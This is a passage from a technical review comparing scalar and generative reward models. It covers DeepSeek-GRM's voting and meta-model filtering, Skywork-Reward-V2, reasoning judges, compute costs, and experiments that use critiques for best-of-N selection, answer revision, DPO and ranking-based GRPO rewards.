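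The same breakdown also wrongly gives the semi-scalar model the generative pairwise judge's four greedy-decoding scores, which average to the judge's total of 83.4 rather than the semi-scalar model's 82.0. Both errors remain in the third version of the paper. Given the uncertainty, the safest reading is that DeepSeek-GRM with one critique is about as accurate overall as the Bradley–Terry model.

### What a reference changes

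DeepSeek-GRM's score on PPE Correctness, which tests verifiable tasks, rises from 59.8 to 91.6 when the model can see the correct answer. The improvement is largest on tasks with a definite answer to match. The model then scores 99.8 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 97.5 on MATH, but 86.6 on code and 75.9 on following instructions.

DeepSeek-GRM can usually tell which answer matches a given solution but is weaker at finding the solution itself. Stronger reasoning also helps. DeepSeek-R1, which writes much longer chains of thought, scored 95.6 on the reasoning part of RewardBench in a 300-question sample, compared with 83.8 for DeepSeek-GRM on the full set. But R1 scored only 73.3 on safety, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 88.0, so longer reasoning didn't improve judgment in every category.

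The 91.6 score isn't evidence of an advantage over scalar models, because Liu and colleagues didn't give those models the reference answers. A developer who has a reference answer can also often check a response by rule, without a reward model. Giving a reward model the reference is most useful when a correct answer can take many forms and exact matching would reject some of them.

### The case for a well-trained scalar model

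The scalar models in these experiments had fairly small training sets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to much more data. Their team at Skywork AI, a different group from DeepSeek-GRM's, collected 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million of them, and trained eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

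Most of the effort went into labelling the data. For each pair in an initial pool, a language model listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. People checked a small set, using search engines to verify facts and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. After each round, the team tested the reward model and looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. Once they had about a million pairs, they used the resulting reward models to help select millions more without further human labelling.

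The guidelines resemble DeepSeek-GRM's principles, but Skywork needed them only to prepare the data, not to produce every score. A scalar model's training labels can evidently include some of what a generative judge contributes.

These are the results for the largest and smallest Skywork models built on Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, next to DeepSeek-GRM with one critique:

| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
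|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Even the smallest Skywork model has a higher average than DeepSeek-GRM, which is 45 times its size. The two differ in more than design: Skywork's base model, Qwen3, is newer than DeepSeek-GRM's Gemma 2, and Skywork used about 110 times as many preference pairs as DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage. The result does show that better data and a better base model can matter far more than the choice between scalar and generative models, which made a one-point difference in the DeepSeek experiment.

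The RMB score also shows that scalar models aren't inherently poor at judging harmlessness. A model that got every helpfulness question right but did as badly on harmlessness as DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry baseline would score only 71. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 81.2, so it must have judged harmlessness better than that baseline.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn against relying on RewardBench alone, since gains there from about 80 to over 90 often don't carry over to other tests. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has harder questions and requires the judge to pick the best of several answers. The same Skywork model scored 78.2 on it, compared with 64.9 for GPT-4o and 64.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general models from 2024, so the gap doesn't show that the Skywork model is better than newer generative models trained to judge.

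### Which kind leads in 2026

Wu and colleagues provide a closer contest, because their model and the best Skywork model in their comparison both started from Qwen3-8B:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Fast-Slow, always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Fast-Slow, reasoning when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

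The scalar model is slightly ahead on two of the three tests, but the generative model has the higher average because of its large lead on RM-Bench. At this size, neither kind is clearly more accurate. But Wu and colleagues used only 20,000 training examples, less than a thousandth of Skywork's 26 million. Written reasoning seems to make much better use of scarce preference data, probably because the base model can already reason and only needs to learn to apply that ability to judging.

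Wu and colleagues' combined mode answers immediately when the model is confident and reasons only when it isn't. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time, with no loss in average accuracy. They also found that existing scalar models do better on RM-Bench's easy questions and generative ones do better on the hard questions, so using both makes sense.

Whether scalar or generative models do better may depend on their size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Lambert's judgment that generative reward models tend to score lower on standard tests therefore seems to fit small models better than large ones. A scalar model is still a strong choice when a small reward model has to score millions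 of answers and there is plenty of good training data. Generative models make more sense when preference data is scarce, or when the developer can afford a larger judge and the questions need reasoning.

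## Sampling experiments: what more computation buys and costs

A scalar reward model uses a fixed amount of computation for each answer, but a generative one can use more, either by writing several critiques and combining their scores or by reasoning longer before it gives a score. Researchers call this inference-time scaling because the extra computation happens when the model is used, not during training. The case for DeepSeek-GRM depends heavily on this scaling, since with one critique the model is only about as accurate overall as a scalar one.

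### Voting over several critiques

To vote, DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers k times. Each time, a program shuffles the answers, and the model samples new principles, a new critique and new scores. The program then adds up the scores for each answer i:

total for answer i = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ

Sᵢⱼ is the score from 1 to 10 that critique j gives answer i. The method adds up each answer's scores across all the critiques. Liu and colleagues call this voting, but a critique that scores two answers 9 and 3 has more influence on the result than one that scores them 7 and 6.

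Adding up the scores from several critiques gives a finer scale. One critique can give only ten different scores, while the total of eight can be any whole number from 8 to 80. Two answers that both deserve about a 7 will often tie in a single critique but much less often in the total. In the benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues broke ties at random, so any tie could lead to a wrong answer. Ties are also useless in GRPO training.

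Adding the scores also cancels some mistakes. If the model tends to favour the first answer, shuffling the order spreads that advantage over all the answers. An oversight in one critique matters less when seven others don't share it. But if every critique overlooks the same fault, adding their scores won't correct the error.

### The meta reward model

Some critiques are worse than others, and in a plain vote they all count. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to score the critiques themselves. It is a scalar model based on Gemma-2-27B, the same base as DeepSeek-GRM. It reads the question, the answers and one critique with its principles, and outputs a single number, m. Its training loss is binary cross-entropy:

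loss = −c · log σ(m) − (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(m))

Here c is 1 if the critique gave the highest score to the answer that the preference label marks as best, and 0 otherwise. The model thus learns to use σ(m) as an estimate of the probability that a critique's verdict is right. Its training critiques came partly from DeepSeek-V2.5, without hints, and partly from DeepSeek-GRM, whose critiques it later filters. Normally, only the half of the critiques with the highest meta scores count in the vote.

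A critique that picks the right answer for a false reason is labeled a positive example in the meta model's training, as it was in DeepSeek-GRM's own training. So when Liu and colleagues say the meta model filters out low-quality critiques, "low-quality" means likely to have the wrong verdict.

### Three critiques of two programs

Liu and colleagues illustrate voting with a programming question in which a user asks for a function that lists the terms of a "Tribonacci" sequence. The first term is 3. When n is even, term n is 1 + n/2. Each odd term after the first is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it.

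To calculate an odd term, a program needs the even term after it, which is 1 + (n + 1)/2. Program 2 uses this formula, but program 1 adds an extra n by mistake. For n = 3, the right answer is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Program 2 returns 8 and program 1 returns 11.

DeepSeek-GRM wrote three critiques:

| | Program 1 (wrong) | Program 2 (right) | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| Critique 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
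| Critique 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first critique objects to the formula for odd terms in both programs, although program 2's is correct, and gives the programs equal scores. The other two critiques, written with the programs in reverse order, identify the real mistake, so the vote picks the right program by 27 to 20.

The meta model also rates the critiques sensibly. Its score for the first one corresponds to a probability of about one in seven million that the verdict is right. That is far too extreme, but a low score is correct because the tie counts as a wrong verdict. Leaving that critique out would change the totals to 19 and 12, but the gap would still be 7, so the filter makes no difference in this case.

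The example shows voting working as intended, which isn't typical of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments of code. On the code test MBPP-Plus, it scored 50.1 with one critique, no better than chance. It scored 49.9 with 32 votes and 50.8 when the meta model filtered them.

### What the votes gained

Liu and colleagues ran the sampling experiments on the same four benchmarks as their comparison with scalar models:

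| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One critique, sampled | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 critiques, best 4 vote | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 critiques, best 16 vote | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
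| 32 critiques, best one only | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

"Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling" reports that voting improves DeepSeek-GRM's score over a single sampled critique by 2.7 points with 8 votes and 3.1 with 32. But a developer who wants only one critique would use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9. Eight votes improve on that by 0.7 points and 32 by 1.1, so most of the gain from plain voting recovers the two points lost by sampling at random. The loss is largest on RMB, possibly because some of its questions have several answers to score at once, which makes ties for first place more likely.

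Voting would help far more if the critiques' mistakes were independent. If each critique independently had a 68% chance of picking the better of two answers, a majority of seven would be right about 85% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM actually scores 70.6 with eight critiques, though the comparison is rough because not all of the tests use pairs of answers. Its critiques evidently tend to go wrong on the same questions.

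The other judges trained from Gemma-2-27B gained less from eight samples. The semi-scalar model went from 68.5 to 68.8. Liu and colleagues attribute this small gain to its scalar head, which returned nearly the same number even when the critique changed a lot. The generative pairwise judge gained 0.6 points by majority vote, or 1.1 with each vote weighted by the probability of its verdict token.

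Reinforcement learning seems to have made voting more useful. Before this training, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.8 with one sampled critique, about the same as afterwards, but eight votes raised the score by only 1.5 points. Perhaps the training made the critiques' mistakes more varied, so that more of them cancel out.

The evidence that principles make voting work is weaker. Liu and colleagues suggest that each set of principles offers a different point of view and many sets together cover a question better. But when they removed the principles, eight votes still scored 68.0, compared with 67.5 for greedy decoding. That gain of 0.5 is close to the full model's 0.7. Principles improve the judgments, but voting seems to help about as much without them.

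Ke and colleagues had found a similar pattern with CritiqueLLM the year before. Compared with greedy decoding, combining five sampled critiques raised its correlation with human grades on AlignBench from 0.555 to 0.573 with a reference, and from 0.366 to 0.384 without one. In pairwise comparisons, agreement fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1% with a reference and from 58.8% to 58.4% without. Five critiques beat a single sampled one in all four settings, so here too, some of the benefit of voting came from undoing the harm of random sampling. Only grading improved over greedy decoding, perhaps because a combined grade can be finer than a single grade, while a combined verdict is still a win, a loss or a tie. Ke and colleagues kept greedy decoding for their main results, noting that it takes less computation.

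### How much the scalar filter contributes

With 32 critiques, voting adds 1.1 points to the score from greedy decoding, and the meta reward model adds another 1.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a scalar model, the type of model DeepSeek-GRM was meant to improve on.

In the last row of the table, the meta model picks one critique out of 32, with no vote. The overall score is 71.5, higher than when all 32 critiques vote. On verifiable tasks (PPE Correctness), this is the best setting, and its 65.2 comes close to the Bradley–Terry scalar model's 66.7. On RMB, however, it scores only 65.2, barely more than a critique sampled at random, while a plain vote scores 69.7. Letting the best 16 critiques vote combines the scalar model's ability to recognize right answers to verifiable questions with the vote, which is more useful for judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

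About two thirds of the filter's gain on verifiable tasks comes from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. The filter raised the IFEval score from 61.0 to 70.4, and raised scores on mathematics, science, general knowledge and code by between 0.6 and 2.6 points.

With eight critiques, however, the filter lowered the score on pairs of answers that test harmlessness from 77.1 to 74.6, a drop that disappeared with 32 critiques. The Bradley–Terry model did badly on the same kind of question, so a scalar filter may introduce some of a scalar model's weaknesses.

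It is unclear how the meta model recognizes a good critique. It might check the critique's reasoning, but its input also includes the answers, and it is trained to predict whether the critique chose the right one. It could learn to judge the answers directly and then give high scores to critiques that reach the same verdict. It would then be an ordinary scalar reward model that outputs its verdict as critique scores, and readers could learn little from the surviving critiques about why they survived. One test would be to train a scalar model of the same size on the same labels, without critiques, and use its verdict to decide which critiques count in the vote. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

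Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that a learned scorer beats a plain vote. In *Reason Only When Needed*, they used a small model to choose the best of several chains of reasoning. When they replaced it with a majority vote, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 78.4% to 72.8%. They checked the errors and found that the vote had often chosen plausible but wrong reasoning.

### Is sampling better than a bigger model?

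Liu and colleagues argue that extra sampling can improve a judge more than extra parameters can. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5 on RewardBench, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version that wrote one greedy critique and scored 88.4. With the meta model, the smaller version scored 89.8 with only eight critiques.

But the two versions were trained differently. Because they lacked computing resources, Liu and colleagues gave the models above 27 billion parameters no reinforcement learning and only 50,000 sampled critiques, compared with 186,000 for the 27B model. A fairer comparison is with the 27B model before reinforcement learning, which scored 84.5 with one critique and 85.3 with eight votes. That is about three points below the 671B version, even though the 27B model was trained on more critiques. On this evidence, size helps more than eight votes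 when the training is similar. Voting could also be used with the larger model, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

The smaller model also does not save computation in this comparison. The 671B version is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so thirty-two critiques from a 27B model take roughly 23 times as much arithmetic as one critique of the same length from the larger model. The smaller model does save memory. It fits on one or two GPUs, while the larger one needs a whole cluster node or more, and for many research groups this determines which model they can use.

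Better data can also improve results with less computation than sampling. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.8 with 32 critiques and the meta model. Skywork's scalar model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored slightly higher, 73.3, in a single pass, after training on far more preference pairs and from a newer base model.

### Tokens per reward

The cost of a reward depends on two things that are easy to confuse: how much computation it takes in total, and how long one has to wait for it. A rough calculation shows how they differ. Assume a question of 100 tokens with two answers of 400 tokens each. The scalar model reads the question and one answer at a time. DeepSeek-GRM reads the question, both answers and 900 tokens of instructions, then writes a critique of 400 tokens that scores both. The meta model reads the question, the answers and each critique. All three models are the same size. The cost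 for each answer scored is then:

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total, scalar = 1 | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One critique | 900 | 200 | 2.2 | about 400 |
| Eight critiques | 7,200 | 1,600 | 17.6 | about 400 |
| Eight critiques and meta model | 12,400 | 1,600 | 28 | about 400 |

A single critique only about doubles the number of tokens but multiplies the waiting time, because the model generates the critique one token at a time. For the same reason, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats scalar scoring as considerably less demanding than generating the policy's answers.

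Going from one critique to eight multiplies the total computation by eight, but the critiques can run in parallel, so the wait hardly changes. A server could reduce the total by reusing its work on the instructions and question, which are the same for every critique. Counting tokens understates the GPU time that writing takes, because the GPU must load the model's weights from memory again for each new token. This is inefficient unless the GPU is writing many texts at once.

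Wu and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter fast-slow judge. It took 117 milliseconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give one after reasoning, about 230 times as long.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative reward models are much less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, and that this holds back their large-scale use in online reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers must be scored during training. They add that sampling about eight critiques in parallel shouldn't increase the delay much, which is true for a single request on a machine with spare capacity. In a training run, however, thousands of answers are waiting for scores and the GPUs are already busy, so total computation matters more than the delay for each request. On the assumptions above, scoring a million pairs means processing 1 billion tokens with a scalar model, 17.6 billion with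 eight critiques, and 28 billion with eight critiques and the meta model.

*RM-R1* (2025), a paper on another reasoning reward model, proposes reducing the delay by having the policy start on its next batch of answers while the reward model scores the current one. Each step then takes only as long as the slower job. The paper says the two jobs often take similar amounts of time on complex tasks, so overlapping them could eliminate most of the wait. This doesn't reduce the computation, though, and the reward model still needs its own GPUs.

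Developers can also reduce computation by judging several answers together. DeepSeek-GRM can score a whole group in one critique, and on RMB's best-of-N questions this was about as accurate as judging the answers in pairs (62.3 for groups against 62.1 for pairs on helpfulness, and 57.0 against 57.5 on harmlessness). For eight answers, a pairwise judge needs 28 comparisons to match each answer against every other, or seven to run a knockout tournament. Liu and colleagues also suggest reducing computation by writing the principles for each question in advance and storing them.

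Training DeepSeek-GRM was cheap by comparison. Fine-tuning took 19.2 hours and reinforcement learning 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs. Together, that is about 4,450 GPU-hours, or $9,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the cost of sampling DeepSeek-V2.5's critiques, training the meta model and searching for the right settings. After training, developers still pay for critiques every time they score an answer.

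### Longer reasoning instead of more samples

A judge can also use extra tokens for one long chain of reasoning. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 84.9 on RewardBench, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 with a single greedy critique. They concluded that long reasoning doesn't significantly improve a general-purpose reward model.

This test is weak because R1 had no special training as a judge and was so slow and expensive to run that the test used only 300 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM learned to write longer critiques where reasoning helps. Its critiques grew most on the reasoning questions, where its accuracy also rose sharply. They hardly grew on chat and became slightly shorter on safety.

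*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested long reasoning with training. Its judges, called RRMs, started from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. They then learned by GRPO, with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward as DeepSeek-GRM. For comparison, the same project trained judges called DirectJudge on the same data to give a verdict without reasoning. These are the RewardBench scores:

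| | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 32B | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM, 32B | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM, 32B, 16 votes | 81.4 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 91.9 |
| DirectJudge, 7B | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM, 7B | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| RRM, 7B, 16 votes | 71.5 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 84.8 |

Reasoning helped the judges greatly on questions that require it. Results on other questions were mixed. The larger judge got worse at difficult chat questions, and the smaller one got worse at safety questions. For the 32B judge, one chain of reasoning added 0.8 points to the overall score, and fifteen more added another 0.7. A larger token limit for a single chain also made the judges more accurate at every size tested.

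The RRMs score far higher than DeepSeek-GRM on verifiable tasks. Across three PPE tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 63.6 with 32 votes and 65.0 with the meta model. The 7B RRM averaged 70.3 with one chain of reasoning, and the 32B one averaged 80.7. A small judge that reasons at length can thus beat 32 short critiques from a model almost four times its size. The base models probably explain much of this gap, since the RRMs started from models that had been taught to solve mathematics problems. Still, the results suggest that voting is a poor substitute for being able to work out the answer.

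Research on reasoning in general doesn't settle whether one long chain of thought is better than several parallel samples. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones, though it notes that each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, small reasoning models were about 22% more accurate on mathematics problems when they made several parallel attempts than when they were repeatedly prompted to keep thinking in a single attempt. Neither result is about reward models. A single chain seems better when each step depends on the one before, as in checking a proof, and several samples when the judge's mistakes are random.

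### Cheaper generative rewards

Several projects from 2026 try to keep the accuracy of generative judges with less computation. Wu and colleagues had their model reason only when a quick verdict seemed doubtful, and it lost no average accuracy. The time saved depends on the questions. Their hybrid mode cut the average wait by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, where few cases are clear enough for a quick verdict. The model reliably switched to reasoning when it would help. Among 14,632 cases, reasoning could correct 1,523 wrong first verdicts, and the model went on to reason in 1,459 of them.

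More reasoning can also make a correct verdict wrong. On JudgeBench, longer reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 25.7% of cases and made it wrong in 18.1%. A perfect switch between quick and longer reasoning would have scored about 90, compared with 73 for the actual switch, so better decisions about when to stop reasoning could improve the score more than any number of extra votes.

Xue and colleagues' judge uses disagreement to decide when to reason at length. It makes five quick attempts and accepts the result if at least four agree. Otherwise, it writes longer chains of reasoning and a scorer picks the best. On a set of mathematics problems, 58% needed no long reasoning. Xue and colleagues report that the method cut waiting time by 62% and computation by 49%, but their detailed figures show smaller savings. Time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion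 operations, about a third in each case. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%, so the method is worthwhile even with the smaller savings.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, go further and do away with the written critique. A language model normally picks one token at each step and feeds it back in as input. Their judge, LatentGRM, feeds back a weighted blend of its most probable tokens:

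z = Σ wᵥ · E(v)

E(v) is the list of numbers that represents token v inside the model, and wᵥ is the token's share of the probability. Each blend replaces about nine tokens of text. LatentGRM learns to produce the blends from written critiques, and random changes to the weights produce different samples for voting.

Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes its critiques, training both from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 35,612 examples. Over eight tests, LatentGRM averaged 66.7 with one sample and 69.0 with five votes, while the writing judge averaged 65.0 and 68.1. On the four tests where they measured time, LatentGRM took about a sixth to a seventh as long as the writing judge for five votes. Voting therefore works without text, and at this size written critiques don't seem necessary for accuracy. However, LatentGRM gives its verdict without a critique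 to read. A separate model can later reconstruct an assessment from the saved blends, but that text played no part in the judgment.

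## Experiments that use critique-based rewards to improve a model

A judge can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor guide for improving a model. The direct test is to train a policy on the judge's scores and have people or a different judge grade the result. Researchers have also run two tests that take less compute because they don't change the policy's weights. One uses the judge's scores to choose among several answers, and the other uses its critiques to rewrite an answer.

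### Choosing among 8, 16 or 32 answers

Li and colleagues also ran the best-of-32 test, in which GPT-4 grades the chosen answers out of 10, with six other judges and with smaller pools of 8 and 16 answers. These are the averages for Auto-J, two public preference models (Open-Assistant's and SteamSHP) and ChatGPT:

| Answers written by | N | Auto-J | Open-Assistant | SteamSHP | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
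| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 8 | 8.21 | 8.17 | 8.02 | 8.20 |
| | 16 | 8.33 | 8.28 | 8.01 | 8.14 |
| | 32 | 8.34 | 8.25 | 7.84 | 8.14 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8 | 7.49 | 7.51 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| | 16 | 7.74 | 7.69 | 7.74 | 7.29 |
| | 32 | 7.97 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.32 |

A larger pool contains more good answers, but also more answers that a judge mistakenly scores highly. With SteamSHP, the LLaMA picks got worse as the pool grew, which is over-optimization on a small scale. Auto-J's picks kept improving, but its lead is small except on Vicuna's answers at N = 32. GPT-4 graded the picks, and Auto-J was trained on GPT-4's judgments, so the grades may favor Auto-J. A scalar model trained on Auto-J's own pairs did about as well.

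The same experiment shows that agreement figures can be misleading. Another judge, WizardLM-13B, had the second-highest correlation with GPT-4's grades (0.41), yet it made the worst picks from Vicuna's answers at every N. Because the correlation pools answers to different questions, a judge can get a high correlation just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

### Rewriting an answer from its critique

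Ke and colleagues tested whether critiques are useful as advice. ChatGPT answered questions from AlignBench. Then ChatGPT itself, GPT-4 or CritiqueLLM criticized the answers without seeing a reference, and ChatGPT rewrote them accordingly. GPT-4 graded the originals and the rewrites out of 10, this time with a reference:

| Critic | Overall | Professional knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | Chinese understanding |
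|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.385 | 5.824 | 5.318 | 6.160 | 6.000 |
| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 6.353 | 5.045 | 5.760 | 6.063 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 6.588 | 4.455 | 6.200 | 6.563 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 | 6.765 | 5.136 | 6.000 | 5.315 |

CritiqueLLM, with 6 billion parameters, was almost as useful a critic overall as GPT-4, while ChatGPT's own critiques made answers slightly worse. But CritiqueLLM's gain was concentrated in professional knowledge. The averages are consistent with a test of 200 questions, 34 of them in that category. If those counts are right, CritiqueLLM's critiques added 29 points in total, with professional knowledge gaining 32 and the other seven categories together losing 3.

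Scores in logic and mathematics each fell by about four points over some two dozen questions, which could be chance. But when Ke and colleagues checked the failures by hand, they found critiques that misjudged the reasoning in the answers. Such critiques can lead a model to rewrite a sound proof and make it worse. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score more than CritiqueLLM's did.

Ke and colleagues didn't have ChatGPT rewrite its answers without a critique, so some of the gain may come simply from a second attempt. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, included this control. Qwen3-8B wrote answers for WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, and then revised them with different kinds of feedback. The original answers scored 72.33 out of 100:

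| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique every time | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique by an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 |
| Critique by a trained 8-billion-parameter critic | +2.78 |

Revision without a critique therefore achieves about a third of the best result. The rest depends on the critique being about the specific answer being revised. The large untrained critic added only half a point over revision alone. In a separate comparison, a judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly any better.

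The critic was trained with GRPO. It wrote four critiques of each answer, and Qwen3-8B revised the answer separately from each one. A judge then read the question, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It assessed whether the critique had found a real weakness, whether the revision acted on it, whether that aspect improved, and whether everything still fitted the original request. The judge's final score, from 1 to 10, was the critic's reward. Critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision, or only for the quality of the critique, produced smaller gains of 2.11 and 1.90 respectively. EnGRICH, by contrast, scores a critique by the decisive points it covers.

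Kim and colleagues then paired the original answers with revisions that a judge preferred, and trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The score for the model's first attempts rose from 72.33 to 75.96. With critiques from the 120-billion-parameter model, which had no special training as a critic, the score reached 75.41, so most of the improvement didn't require such training. Alternating between training the critic and training the model for three rounds gave 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the model trained with the single-round critic on 42, preferred the original model on 3, and judged 5 to be ties.

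### Turning a verdict into a reward

In DPO, the critiques only help produce training examples. Liu and colleagues designed DeepSeek-GRM to provide scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, but they don't report training a policy with it and leave online reinforcement learning to future work.

Wang and colleagues used their matched scalar and generative reward models, both trained on the same 40,500 preference labels, to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with GRPO. The reward models scored the policy's answers to 7,500 prompts in groups of eight.

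Their generative models compared answers in pairs, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for each answer. To produce one, the policy usually writes a single reference answer, and the judge compares each sampled answer with it. The reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "the sampled answer is better".

This probability is a poor measure of quality. Once the judge has written a paragraph in favour of one answer, its verdict is almost settled, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. The remaining variation reflects the judge's confidence, and a judge can be very confident about a small difference. Suppose four answers all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.998, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.997. The mean is 0.99825 and the standard deviation is about 0.00083, so the advantages are −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 and −1.51. GRPO has turned differences in the third decimal place, which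 are probably noise, into full-sized training signals.

Leaving out the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme, but it also gives up the main advantage of a generative judge.

### Rewards from rankings

Wang and colleagues' solution, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), bases rewards on wins instead of the probabilities. In one version, the judge compares the policy's answers with each other, and each answer gets a reward of 0.1 for every other answer it beats. Four answers with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

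A judge's verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose the judge compares each pair eight times and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. No ranking fits all three results. RRC processes the results from largest margin to smallest, so it accepts A over B and then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so it rejects the 5 to 3 result for C over A.

In the other version, a fixed model writes a set of anchor answers in advance, and an answer's reward depends on how many anchors it beats. With eight anchors, this takes fewer comparisons than comparing all the answers with each other only for groups of 18 answers or more. For a group of eight, it takes 64 comparisons instead of 28, although Wang and colleagues present it as needing less computation.

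These are the results with the 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, ranked against each other | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
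| Generative, ranked against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The first two tests measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model, and WildBench grades each answer separately. MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 have fixed answers. With raw verdict probabilities, the generative model beat the scalar one on two tests and lost on three. With rankings, it won all five, by margins too large to dismiss. The fixed-answer tests are especially useful evidence because a policy can't raise its score on them by appealing to a judge's preferences.

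The comparison still gives the generative model an advantage, because Wang and colleagues didn't also rank the scalar model's scores. Sorting eight numbers takes almost no compute, and it might have helped the scalar model too. The results show that rankings make a generative judge much more useful for training, but not whether it beats a scalar model whose scores are also ranked.

Rankings also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Whenever the verdicts among eight answers are consistent, the win counts are 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that the number of wins reflects the size of the difference. Anchors preserve more of this information, since two similar answers will tend to beat the same ones.

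### When every answer gets the same score

DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer its own score, so there are no verdicts to convert. Pointwise scores have a different weakness, which Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered in *QUEST* while training agents that search the web and write reports. At first, their judge marked each criterion for a report as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The total was nearly 1 in about half of all cases. They suspect that judges tend to give generous scores when they have nothing to compare a report with.

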